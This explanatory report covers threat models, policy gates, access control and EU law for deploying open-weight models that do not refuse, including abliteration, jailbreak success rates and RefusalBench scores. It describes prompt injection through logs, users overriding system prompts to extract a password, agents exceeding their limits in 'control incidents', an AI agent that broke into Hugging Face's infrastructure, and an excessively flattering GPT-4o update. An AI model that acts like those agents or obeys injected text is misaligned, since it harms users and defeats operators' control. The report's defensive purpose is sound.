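# Deploying open-weight models that do not refuse: threat models, policy gates, access control and audit

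## Models that do not refuse, and what their makers leave to the deployer

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight language model. The companies that release such models mostly train them to decline requests that look harmful. But some open-weight models do nearly everything a user asks, either because their makers trained them that way or because somebody altered them after release. Hobbyists, companies and security teams run these non-refusing models on their own machines. The makers leave the deployer to decide what people may do with the model and to build the controls that enforce those rules. The deployer is the organisation that runs the model for its own staff or offers it to others.

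With a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude, the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can see requests, put filters around the model and close accounts. A company that publishes the weights gives all of this up. OpenAI concedes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals, and that it could not then add mitigations or revoke access.

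### How a model comes to refuse, or not to

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge body of it. Its developer then trains it on instructions paired with good answers to make it an assistant. If some of those answers are refusals, the model learns when to refuse and how to word it. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models* (May 2023), traced the refusals of many early open models to example answers their developers had collected from ChatGPT, some of which were refusals. The big companies train refusal on purpose. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), they have large numbers of workers teaching models when and how to decline.

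A deployer can shape what a model does more easily with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the deployer's software places ahead of the conversation. One published example tells a model that it is a programming assistant for the language Go and should answer in Go even if the user asks for something else. The deployer can rewrite the prompt in a minute, without retraining the model.

Hartford's own models, the Dolphin family, are trained on examples that leave out refusals. Nous Research gets a similar result with its Hermes family by a different method. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) call their models "neutrally-aligned" and emphasize steerability, meaning that the deployer's instructions, more than the maker's policies, are supposed to determine how the model behaves. They trained on about five million examples, many of them exercises in reasoning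 or in following a requested format. When they tested a system prompt against flattery, it changed only the surface politeness of most models' answers, while in Hermes it also changed the written reasoning that came before the answer. This is their own interpretation of a handful of samples, so it illustrates what they were aiming for but is weak evidence that they achieved it. Other people alter a finished model's weights so that it stops refusing, a practice known as abliteration.

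A model trained to refuse gives its deployer a check on every request, built and paid for by someone else. The check needs no staff and covers requests the deployer never thought about. It is also unreliable. NPR notes that some harmful requests get through, that users complain about chatbots turning down innocuous ones, and that clever phrasing can turn a "no" into a "yes".

The reliability of refusals varies a good deal between models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a general-purpose open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits from the comparison, but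 that conflict of interest does not easily explain a failure rate of at least 64%. A deployer who relies on an ordinary open-weight model's refusals may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

Conversely, models with a reputation for never refusing sometimes balk. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* (2023), a reporter asked an early Dolphin model about suicide. The model first produced a warning and a hotline number, then gave a harmful answer once he insisted.

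### Measuring non-refusal

Refusal is a matter of degree, and Nous Research built RefusalBench to measure it. Teknium and colleagues listed 32 categories of requests that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 classifies each answer as a refusal or not. The published score is the average of five runs, and a higher score means fewer refusals.

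In three categories, a model earns credit for refusing rather than answering: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. To score 100, a model must refuse every request in those three categories and answer every request in the other 29. So even a maker that advertises low refusal rates wants its model to refuse some requests.

The table combines scores from Teknium and colleagues with newer ones from the model card for Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3*. In "reasoning" mode, the model writes out its working before it answers.

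| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4.3 36B, reasoning off | 74.6 |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning on | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B, reasoning on | 72.3 |
| Hermes 4 70B, reasoning on | 59.5 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning on | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 70B, reasoning off | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning off | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 42.2 |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning off | 39.9 |
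| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

Training clearly changes the score. Llama 3.1 405B scores 21.7, while Hermes 4 405B, which Nous Research built on it, scores 57.1 with reasoning on. The deployer's choice of reasoning mode can change the score almost as much. Switching reasoning on raises the 14B model's score from 39.9 to 74.3 with no change to the weights, so a test in one mode does not measure how the model behaves in the other.

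Nous Research's model card labels the score column as the percentage of questions answered, which can't be quite right because refusals in three categories also count toward the score. The card lists the previous best Hermes result as 59.5, but the technical report gives 74.3 for the 14B model, so the real improvement is about a third of a point. All the comparison models date from 2025 or earlier. A single score doesn't show which kinds of request get an answer, which is what a deployer would most want to know, but Nous Research has published the full sets of answers, so a deployer can check. The benchmark also registers only whether the model declined, so a wrong or useless answer to a dangerous question counts the same as an expert one.

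Most available figures for other non-refusing models come from the models' distributors. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that one uploader on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, claims an altered version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The company Venice.ai reports a 2.2% refusal rate for a Dolphin model it commissioned. Each used its own prompts, so the two figures can't be compared with each other or with RefusalBench. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj found that models of this type complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests, so the label "uncensored" is a weak guide to what a given model will do.

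NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of tags. The largest census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 related repositories. Only 3,471 of those are original models. Most of the rest are compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and these stay available when Hugging Face removes the original. A language model sorted the repositories and no human checked the results, so the total is approximate.

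### Why people make them, and why others object

Hartford's essay is still the fullest case for such models, and he gives four reasons. First, American popular culture, which he thinks ChatGPT's training reflects, is not the only culture. Second, refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. Third, a person's own computer should do what its owner wants. The fourth reason, which he calls "composable alignment", matters most for a deployer. Each organisation should be able to add its own rules as a separate layer, and he argues that this requires starting from a model with no one else's rules built in. He told 404 Media that he does not oppose alignment and that "it belongs in the hands of the service providers". Catholic community services could then have one AI and Planned Parenthood another.

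The composability argument is sound for a deployer that has to permit something the original maker forbids. It is weaker for one that only wants stricter rules, because that deployer can add them to an ordinary model's refusals. Hartford grants that a popular, public-facing chatbot should resist dangerous questions.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for altering models, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever". He said that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that AI is an information system like a search engine, which criminals use because it is a tool. People with no stake in his project also see uses for unrestricted models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentioned catching bad actors and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism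 research consortium, said police might use them to simulate possible attacks.

Hunter is still worried. The tone of some altered models struck him more than the information they gave. They encourage the user enthusiastically, and he fears how that affects somebody with no other social connection. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he thinks mass distribution of models without them is a different matter. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3, with such weak safeguards, considerably increases attackers' ability to break into computer systems. They add that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities.

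Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone adds the second layer. Hartford's scheme assumes a responsible service provider, but nothing in the model requires one. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications on GitHub that use or recommend a non-refusing model. Dolphin models power 30% of them. The researchers classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious in design, for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. These figures are discouraging, but the sample is skewed for this report's purposes, since a bank or hospital running such a model internally would not publish its code on GitHub.

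Deployers also cannot expect makers to solve the problem through engineering. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that open weights benefit research, access and transparency, but that the technical methods for reducing their risks are immature. Andrew Arditi, whose research provided the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

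### Hugging Face's locked-out investigators

An incident at Hugging Face provided a concrete example of this argument in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent system, later found to be an OpenAI model under test, had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys.

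Hugging Face's incident responders first tried leading models behind commercial interfaces. The providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. Those guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's environment.

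GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, is an ordinary model and should not be classed as non-refusing. Z.ai's model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, describes it as a flagship for long tasks and coding under the permissive MIT licence, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8* catalogue entry lists chatbots and agent systems among its uses. Hugging Face reports no changes to it. The investigators avoided the providers' guardrails, which can include both a hosted model's own refusals and the filters a provider runs around it, and the disclosure does not distinguish between them.

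Hugging Face adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A hosted provider looking at a page of exploit code has little to judge by besides the text, whereas Hugging Face, using its own servers, knew who was asking and why. The case supports the narrower point that a deployer with that knowledge can set more precise limits than a model's refusals provide.

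### What the makers tell deployers to add

Makers say little about how to draw those lines. The clearest instruction from the maker of a non-refusing model is one sentence on the old model card for dphn's *dolphin-2.2-70b*. After warning that the model will comply even with unethical requests, Hartford advises users to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service". He does not say what such a layer contains or how to test it.

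The newer card for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* omits even that sentence. It promotes the model as giving control to the system owner, who writes the system prompt, decides the alignment and keeps the data. It urges deployers to set a system prompt, because the model's default behavior may not be what they want. It also holds users responsible for whatever the model generates, as they would be for their use of a knife or a car.

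The Hermes cards cover even less of this subject. Nous Research's *Hermes-4-14B* describes the model as "aligned to you", reports much lower refusal rates and explains that added system instructions will adjust the model's policies and style. It gives detailed directions for connecting tools, but neither it nor the Hermes 4.3 card covers filters, access control or logging. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* pitches that model for "enterprise self-deployment", so a hobbyist audience can't explain the omission.

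OpenAI, whose gpt-oss models had the lowest RefusalBench scores in the table, gives more practical guidance. It writes that in some contexts developers and enterprises will need extra safeguards to reproduce the system-level protections around its hosted models. It called its document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It also warns developers to filter or summarise the models' raw chain of thought, the working they write before an answer, before showing it to users, because OpenAI did not train the models to make that text meet its content standards.

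One of OpenAI's test results is relevant to the Dolphin and Hermes advice. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages over developers' messages, and developers' messages over users'. It then tested whether users could override the instructions above theirs, for instance by getting the model to reveal a password that the system message said to protect. Both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, and the company concludes that developers may be less able to stop misuse through the system message. OpenAI did not test Dolphin or Hermes. But if a model trained specifically to rank its instructions can fail to follow that ranking, a deployer has little reason to treat a system prompt as an enforced rule rather than a request that a user's message might override.

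At least one company, the start-up Abliteration, sells the missing layer. It launched a hosted non-refusing model based on GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the model still will not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was commercialising dangerous capabilities with no oversight. The company's own page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises machine-readable policies, separate access keys for each project, audits, and zero data retention by default. A buyer would still have to write the policy, and would want to ask how much an audit can reconstruct under that default.

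## How a threat model decides which safeguards are needed

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm through a deployment, by what route, and how badly. A deployer needs one before it can write a sensible policy, because it has to know what the policy should prevent. Two organisations that run the same non-refusing model may need very different safeguards, because a model that summarises server logs for five analysts can cause different kinds of harm from one that chats with teenagers.

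The most detailed official guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary document numbered AI 800-1 by NIST, the US standards agency. The latest version is the second public draft. The Institute wrote it mainly for companies that develop models but asks deployers to consult the same practices, especially those on adding safeguards before launch and monitoring afterwards.

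The remaining safeguards come from ordinary computer security. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 divides the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover (SiliconANGLE, *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption*, 2025). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, applies that framework to AI agents, meaning models that take actions through tools. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The agencies wrote the document for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and add that the practices may also apply to deployers.

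Neither document's method would identify the risk to a person who asks a question in good faith and is harmed by the answer. The Institute covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidents, while the agencies cover agents that do things nobody told them to do.

### The method in six steps

Suppose a company wants a non-refusing model to analyse its logs after a break-in, much as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

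A threat model starts by listing the data, tools and networks the deployment can reach, and the people who will read its output. The log tool can read copies of the logs, which may contain passwords, and write a report for a few analysts, but it cannot reach the internet. This list comes first because it can matter more than the choice of model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that changing the deployment environment can significantly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same. The list therefore needs updating whenever somebody connects a new tool.

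The second step is to list the sources of harm. For the log tool, the least obvious source is the attacker who broke in. Attackers choose some of the text in the logs, so they can leave instructions for whatever model later reads the logs.

Third, the company traces the route from each source to the harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends breaking a harm into a chain of tasks and asking how much the model contributes to each one. The easiest step to block may not involve the model at all. In the log example, the attacker plants a sentence, the model treats it as an instruction and leaves an event out of its report, and an analyst believes the report. The company can't stop attackers from writing things in its logs, but it can have analysts compare the report with the raw events.

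The fourth step is to estimate how often each route will lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. The Institute suggests using both numbers and verbal ratings, then comparing the result with what attackers could already do using other tools. It calls the difference marginal risk. Most deployers have no data of their own before launch and will have to guess, but a guess to the nearest factor of ten is often enough to rank the routes.

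In the fifth step, the company assigns a safeguard to each route that matters and gathers evidence that the safeguard works. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants this evidence before anyone relies on the safeguard. Some of it can come from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The institute advises comparing the testers' skill, time and resources with a real attacker's, and making the testers' job easier if they fall short. If two colleagues fail to trick the log tool in a short test, the company has learned very little about what a criminal could do in a month.

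Finally, the company records the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepts it. The Institute says that a deployer that can't manage the remaining risk should consider changing or delaying the deployment. Naming a person goes beyond this advice, but it is worthwhile because otherwise the engineer who configures the system accepts the risk by default, perhaps without noticing. The person who signs should have the authority to stop the launch.

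### Six sources of harm

The threat most people picture is an authorised user with bad intent, such as an employee or customer who asks for a phishing email. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this unauthorised use, meaning that someone with legitimate access uses it for a forbidden purpose. A model's refusal stops some of these requests and may deter people who aren't very determined. To replace refusals, the deployer needs a policy gate, a component outside the model that decides whether a request, answer or action may proceed under the deployer's written rules. The gate usually acts on labels from a guard classifier, a separate model that sorts text by type of harm. A user who is refused can reword the request and try again, so the deployer also needs to know who is asking in order to close an account after repeated attempts.

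Outsiders with no right to use the system can still reach it through a stolen key or a server left open to the internet. Much of the official advice on this kind of intrusion concerns theft of the weights, which hardly matters when anyone can download them, unless the deployer has trained the model further on private data. The intruder is more likely to want the hardware, or the documents and tools connected to the model. A model that refuses might withhold a few dangerous answers, but it wouldn't protect customer files. The deployer needs logins, a closed network and limits on what any single key can do.

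A vulnerable user can come to harm without any attacker. Someone in crisis may ask about suicide, or spend weeks talking to a chatbot that agrees with everything they believe. Refusal training probably matters more here than for any other source of harm, and even RefusalBench gives a model credit for refusing requests about self-harm. But refusals only deal with explicit requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that outside evaluations found to be excessively flattering and to encourage self-harm, and which OpenAI rolled back.

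For conversations about suicide, a deployer has to replace both the refusal and the supportive reply that often comes with it. That takes a classifier that considers the whole conversation, a prepared answer that directs the person to human help instead of a bare error message, and age checks wherever minors may use the service.

Hostile instructions can also arrive in a web page, email or log file that the model reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The text might tell the model to forward a file or ignore a finding. Refusals do little to stop this because the instruction usually looks innocent, and forwarding files may be part of the model's normal work. The deployer should assume that some of these instructions will work and restrict what the model can do after it has read outside text, for example by removing tools the task doesn't require and having a person approve any action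 with serious consequences. For the tracing step, deployers can use the draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents that NIST (2026) published in November, which is arranged partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An agent sometimes takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, even though neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a "control incident". Their examples include making unauthorised payments, contacting outside parties and exploiting a person's configuration error. They classify prompt injection separately because the agent is following someone's instructions in that case.

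Refusals don't help against a control incident, because the user's request is legitimate and the model has no reason to decline it. Operators need isolation instead, which means running the model's actions where the operating system or network limits what they can reach. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their task requires, using disposable machines, allowing connections only to a short list of addresses through a monitored gateway, and having a fast way to shut an agent down. They tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

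The sixth source is an insider who changes the system prompt or the policy. Editing the system prompt of a steerable model such as Hermes changes its behaviour for every user. An ordinary model's refusals may partly survive such an edit because they are in the weights, but a non-refusing model lacks this protection. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends two-party control and limits on staff access, mainly for weights. For a model that anyone can download, the deployer should apply them to the prompt and policy files instead. A second person should approve each change, and the system should record it in an audit log that the editor can't alter.

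An ordinary model's refusals, then, wouldn't spare its deployer the work on injected instructions or on agents that stray.

### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

No deployer can afford every safeguard against every source of harm, and most safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. A simple rule helps with the choice:

expected loss = attempts × chance of getting through × harm

For accidents, "attempts" means the number of occasions when the harm could happen. The deployer should add a safeguard when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost, including the value lost by blocking harmless requests.

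Suppose users of a public chat service make 2,000 attempts a year to get help with fraud. If half of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victims $400, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. A filter that catches 80% of the harmful requests (a recall of 80%) would reduce that loss by $320,000, to $80,000.

The filter costs $60,000 a year to run. It also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. With five million harmless requests a year and 50 cents of lost business for each mistake, that adds $25,000, for a total of $85,000 a year. The filter is well worth having in this deployment, but on an internal tool where staff attempt misuse ten times a year, it would prevent only $1,600 in losses.

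Safeguards reduce risk in different ways. A login reduces the number of attempts, a filter reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and isolation reduces the harm if one does. A deployer that considers only filters may miss a cheaper way to reduce risk by the same amount. A second safeguard helps only with what the first one misses, and both may miss the same requests.

The formula has weaknesses. The harm figure has to include harm to everyone, because the fraud victims in the example aren't the deployer's customers. A deployer that counted only its own losses would put the harm near zero and buy no safeguards. The number of attempts also isn't fixed, since more people will try to misuse a service if they hear it has no safeguards.

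The rule does not work for catastrophes. If a successful biological attack would cost $100 billion and one attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to such an attack, the expected loss is $100,000. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss is $1,000. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart in practice, so a deployer could justify nearly any decision by picking the convenient one.

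It is better to set a fixed list of outcomes that the deployment must prevent regardless of the calculated risk. Tse and colleagues draw "red lines" around unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger measures. Their lines cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They wrote for companies that release models, but a deployer can use the same approach.

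A reasonable floor of prohibited uses would include help with weapons that can kill large numbers of people and sexual material involving children, and the law sets its own minimums. Cyber offence is harder to write a rule for because a security team may need to read and write attack code. A floor for that team should forbid attacks on other people's systems rather than the code itself.

Items on the floor deserve stricter treatment than the rest. Their gates should fail closed, blocking the request when a safeguard breaks or gives no answer, and should not exempt senior staff. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests a margin of safety to allow for things such as attackers learning new techniques after launch, with a larger margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

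### Measuring what the model can do without refusals

How much effort the floor requires depends partly on what the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers' published tests may not help much, because they usually cover the version that refuses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software that tests a model before and after its safeguards are removed. The software measures the model's effective dangerous capability, meaning how well it gives accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the two versions.

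A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers know of no such collection and think publishing one could be a security risk, so they multiply two substitute measures. The first is accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The second is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous questions that the model complies with, as judged by another language model. A model with 80% accuracy that complies with 5% of the dangerous questions would score 0.04.

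The table shows the products of their published figures for biology. The "without safeguards" column uses results from one retraining method that the researchers applied to every model. Model names include the size in billions of parameters.

| Model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
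| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, which is broadly right, though it widens for different reasons in the two families. The score without safeguards doubles from the smallest Llama model to the largest. In the Qwen family, that score barely moves above 7B, and much of the widening comes from the original versions, which refuse more as they get larger. The smallest Qwen model complied with most dangerous questions even before retraining, and retraining made it worse at everything.

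For someone deploying a non-refusing model, the "without safeguards" column is more relevant than the gap between results with and without safeguards, because the model has no refusals to remove. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that refusal training hid the knowledge without deleting it. So a large non-refusing model probably knows about as much as the ordinary model it came from.

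These scores are rough. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, which makes the small models look more knowledgeable than they are. Answering multiple-choice questions also requires much less than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger if models do worse on questions that are dangerous. Both model families are now old, so a deployer should test the model it plans to run and treat a low score as a reason for less worry rather than as proof of safety.

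In the same experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues also retrained the models on only safe answers, to imitate a business adapting a model for its own purposes. Before this retraining, the 8B Llama model complied with almost none of the dangerous biology questions. Afterward, it complied with 74% in one version and 86% in another. A company can therefore end up with a non-refusing model without intending to, and its threat model will be wrong if nobody repeats the tests after retraining.

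### One model, three deployments

Suppose an organisation deploys the same non-refusing model in three ways: as a log-analysis tool with no outbound network access, as a public chat service without tools, and as an agent that can run shell commands and use the organisation's credentials. The table shows how the six sources of harm apply to each deployment.

| | Internal log analysis | Public chat service | Agent with shell and credentials |
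|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Copies of logs, a few analysts | Anyone who signs up, possibly children | Files, servers and every account its credentials open |
| Authorised user with bad intent | Few, and known by name: review the logs | Many strangers: filter prompts and answers, suspend accounts | Few, but able to do great damage: require approval for risky commands |
| Outsider | Staff login, internal network only | Accounts and usage limits, since the service is open to the public | Strong login, credentials that expire quickly |
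| Vulnerable user | Rare: normal staff support | A leading risk: crisis detection, prepared replies, age checks | Rare: normal staff support |
| Hostile instructions in documents | Likely: check reports against raw events | Limited unless users can upload files | Severe: restrict actions after the agent reads outside text |
| Model exceeds its task | Little within reach: disposable machine | Little within reach without tools | A leading risk: isolation, short list of allowed addresses, fast shutdown |
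| Insider changes prompt or policy | Could hide events: second approver | Could switch off filters for everyone: second approver and alerts | Could widen permissions: second approver and alerts |
| Most valuable gate | Network block | Filters on prompts and answers | Gate on each action |

The log tool's main safeguard is its lack of a network connection. The model may read passwords, but it can't send them anywhere. A general filter for attack code would do more harm than good. Logs from a break-in are full of attack code, so the filter would lock out the company's investigators, as similar guardrails did to Hugging Face's.

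The chat service, by contrast, would benefit more from filters on prompts and answers than from isolation, which would achieve little because the service has no tools. The deployer knows hardly anything about the users, who may make thousands of harmful attempts a year, and the text itself can do the harm. Filters will wrongly block some harmless requests, but these errors matter little here.

Attacks on the agent are few, but each success is expensive. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 outside documents a year, ten contain hostile instructions, and one of those succeeds and costs $200,000. A better filter might halve the expected loss. If the company instead gives the agent credentials that open only a test copy of the database, a success might cost $5,000, which would cut the expected loss by more than 97%. A text filter also has trouble judging commands, because a command that deletes a temporary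 file can look nearly the same as one that deletes the customer database. The gate therefore has to check what the agent is about to delete.

The threat model that applies to a deployment can easily change, for example when somebody gives the chat service a web browser or lets the log tool open tickets in another system.

### The objection that anyone can download the weights

A policy gate doesn't stop someone from downloading the same model and using it without one. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and note that nobody can reliably stop people from using or sharing existing copies. They give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the enforceability of licences is often limited too, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models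 were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that prohibited this.

The objection is correct about people who run their own copy, because a deployer's safeguards can't bind them. It also affects how much a safeguard is worth, which depends on the marginal harm it prevents. If a skilled user could get the same answer at home within an hour, blocking the request prevents very little harm, and a deployer shouldn't devote much effort to it.

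A host supplies much more than weights, starting with hardware. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, co-wrote that framework and has an interest in stressing this barrier. The barrier is real, though, as Dombrowski and colleagues found when they couldn't alter the 405B Llama model with their own toolkit on eight high-end H100 processors and had to build a separate setup. A company that puts a model of that size behind a web page, as Abliteration did with its version of GLM-5.3, removes the barrier for every customer. The argument is much weaker for small models, because compressed copies run on ordinary computers.

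Casper and colleagues accept that closing a hosted service can make a model much less accessible, even though copies survive. It is hard to say how many would-be misusers this inconvenience deters, but it probably stops many who act on impulse and few who belong to a criminal organisation.

The host may also provide tools and data that don't come with the downloaded weights. Someone who wants a hospital's patient records gains nothing from running the hospital's model at home. The host chooses its audience, too. A fourteen-year-old who uses a chat service for homework and then asks it about self-harm wasn't going to download a model instead. She is better off if the service handles that conversation well, even though the weights are public.

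The objection applies to gates meant to stop malicious users from getting dangerous text, and partly applies when an outsider wants the same thing. It does not apply to the other four cases: vulnerable users, injected instructions, straying agents and disloyal insiders. In those cases the harm occurs through the deployment itself, and often only the deployer can prevent it.

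## What the law and licences require of a deployer

The law may require a filter or a log even if a deployer decides from its threat model that it isn't worth having. Legal duties depend mainly on where a service operates, who uses it and for what, and much less on whether the model itself refuses. A deployer of a non-refusing model can therefore often comply by using effective safeguards outside the model.

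### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. Hermes 4 is a model, and a chat service that runs it behind a login page and a filter is a system. *Article 3* of the Act defines the provider of a system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity.

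An organisation that downloads weights and builds its own tool will often be both a provider and a deployer, because "putting into service" includes first use by the organisation itself. Providers have most of the duties. A company that buys a finished tool for its staff is normally only a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes systems for sorting job applicants and judging creditworthiness. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, modify one substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is "substantial" if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

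Changing a system's purpose may take no technical work. A company that buys a general chat tool and writes a system prompt telling it to rank job applicants has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. A contract can leave the provider's duties with someone else after a rebranding, but Article 25 doesn't provide that option after a substantial modification or a change of purpose.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system built on downloaded weights to have a written agreement with the model's supplier, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that downloads a Dolphin model from Hugging Face seems unlikely to get such an agreement. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office,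 which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, was still preparing guidelines on these responsibilities in June.

### When altering a model makes someone its provider

Providers of general-purpose models have duties of their own, chiefly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have further duties on testing and security. Someone who retrains or abliterates a model needs to know whether they take on any of these duties.

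Under the main test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly anyone reaches that threshold. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples (European Commission, 2025), so to reach the threshold, someone retraining a whole model would need about a third as much data as its maker used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), that is 5 trillion. Nous Research used about five million examples for Hermes 4. Even at 10,000 tokens each, those come to 50 billion tokens, or 1% of the threshold in this example. Abliteration takes far less compute than that.

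A person can therefore remove every refusal from a model and stay below the threshold. But the Commission calls the threshold only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals from a very capable model could plausibly raise its systemic risk significantly, so whoever does it arguably becomes the provider.

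The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead presents the compute threshold as the trigger for the model rules and says most fine-tuning will fall below it. The Commission also concedes that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a modifier below the threshold probably faces little risk under the model rules. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn that downstream developers who compromise a model's safety features can make rules on the original developers ineffective, and abliteration looks like a clear example.

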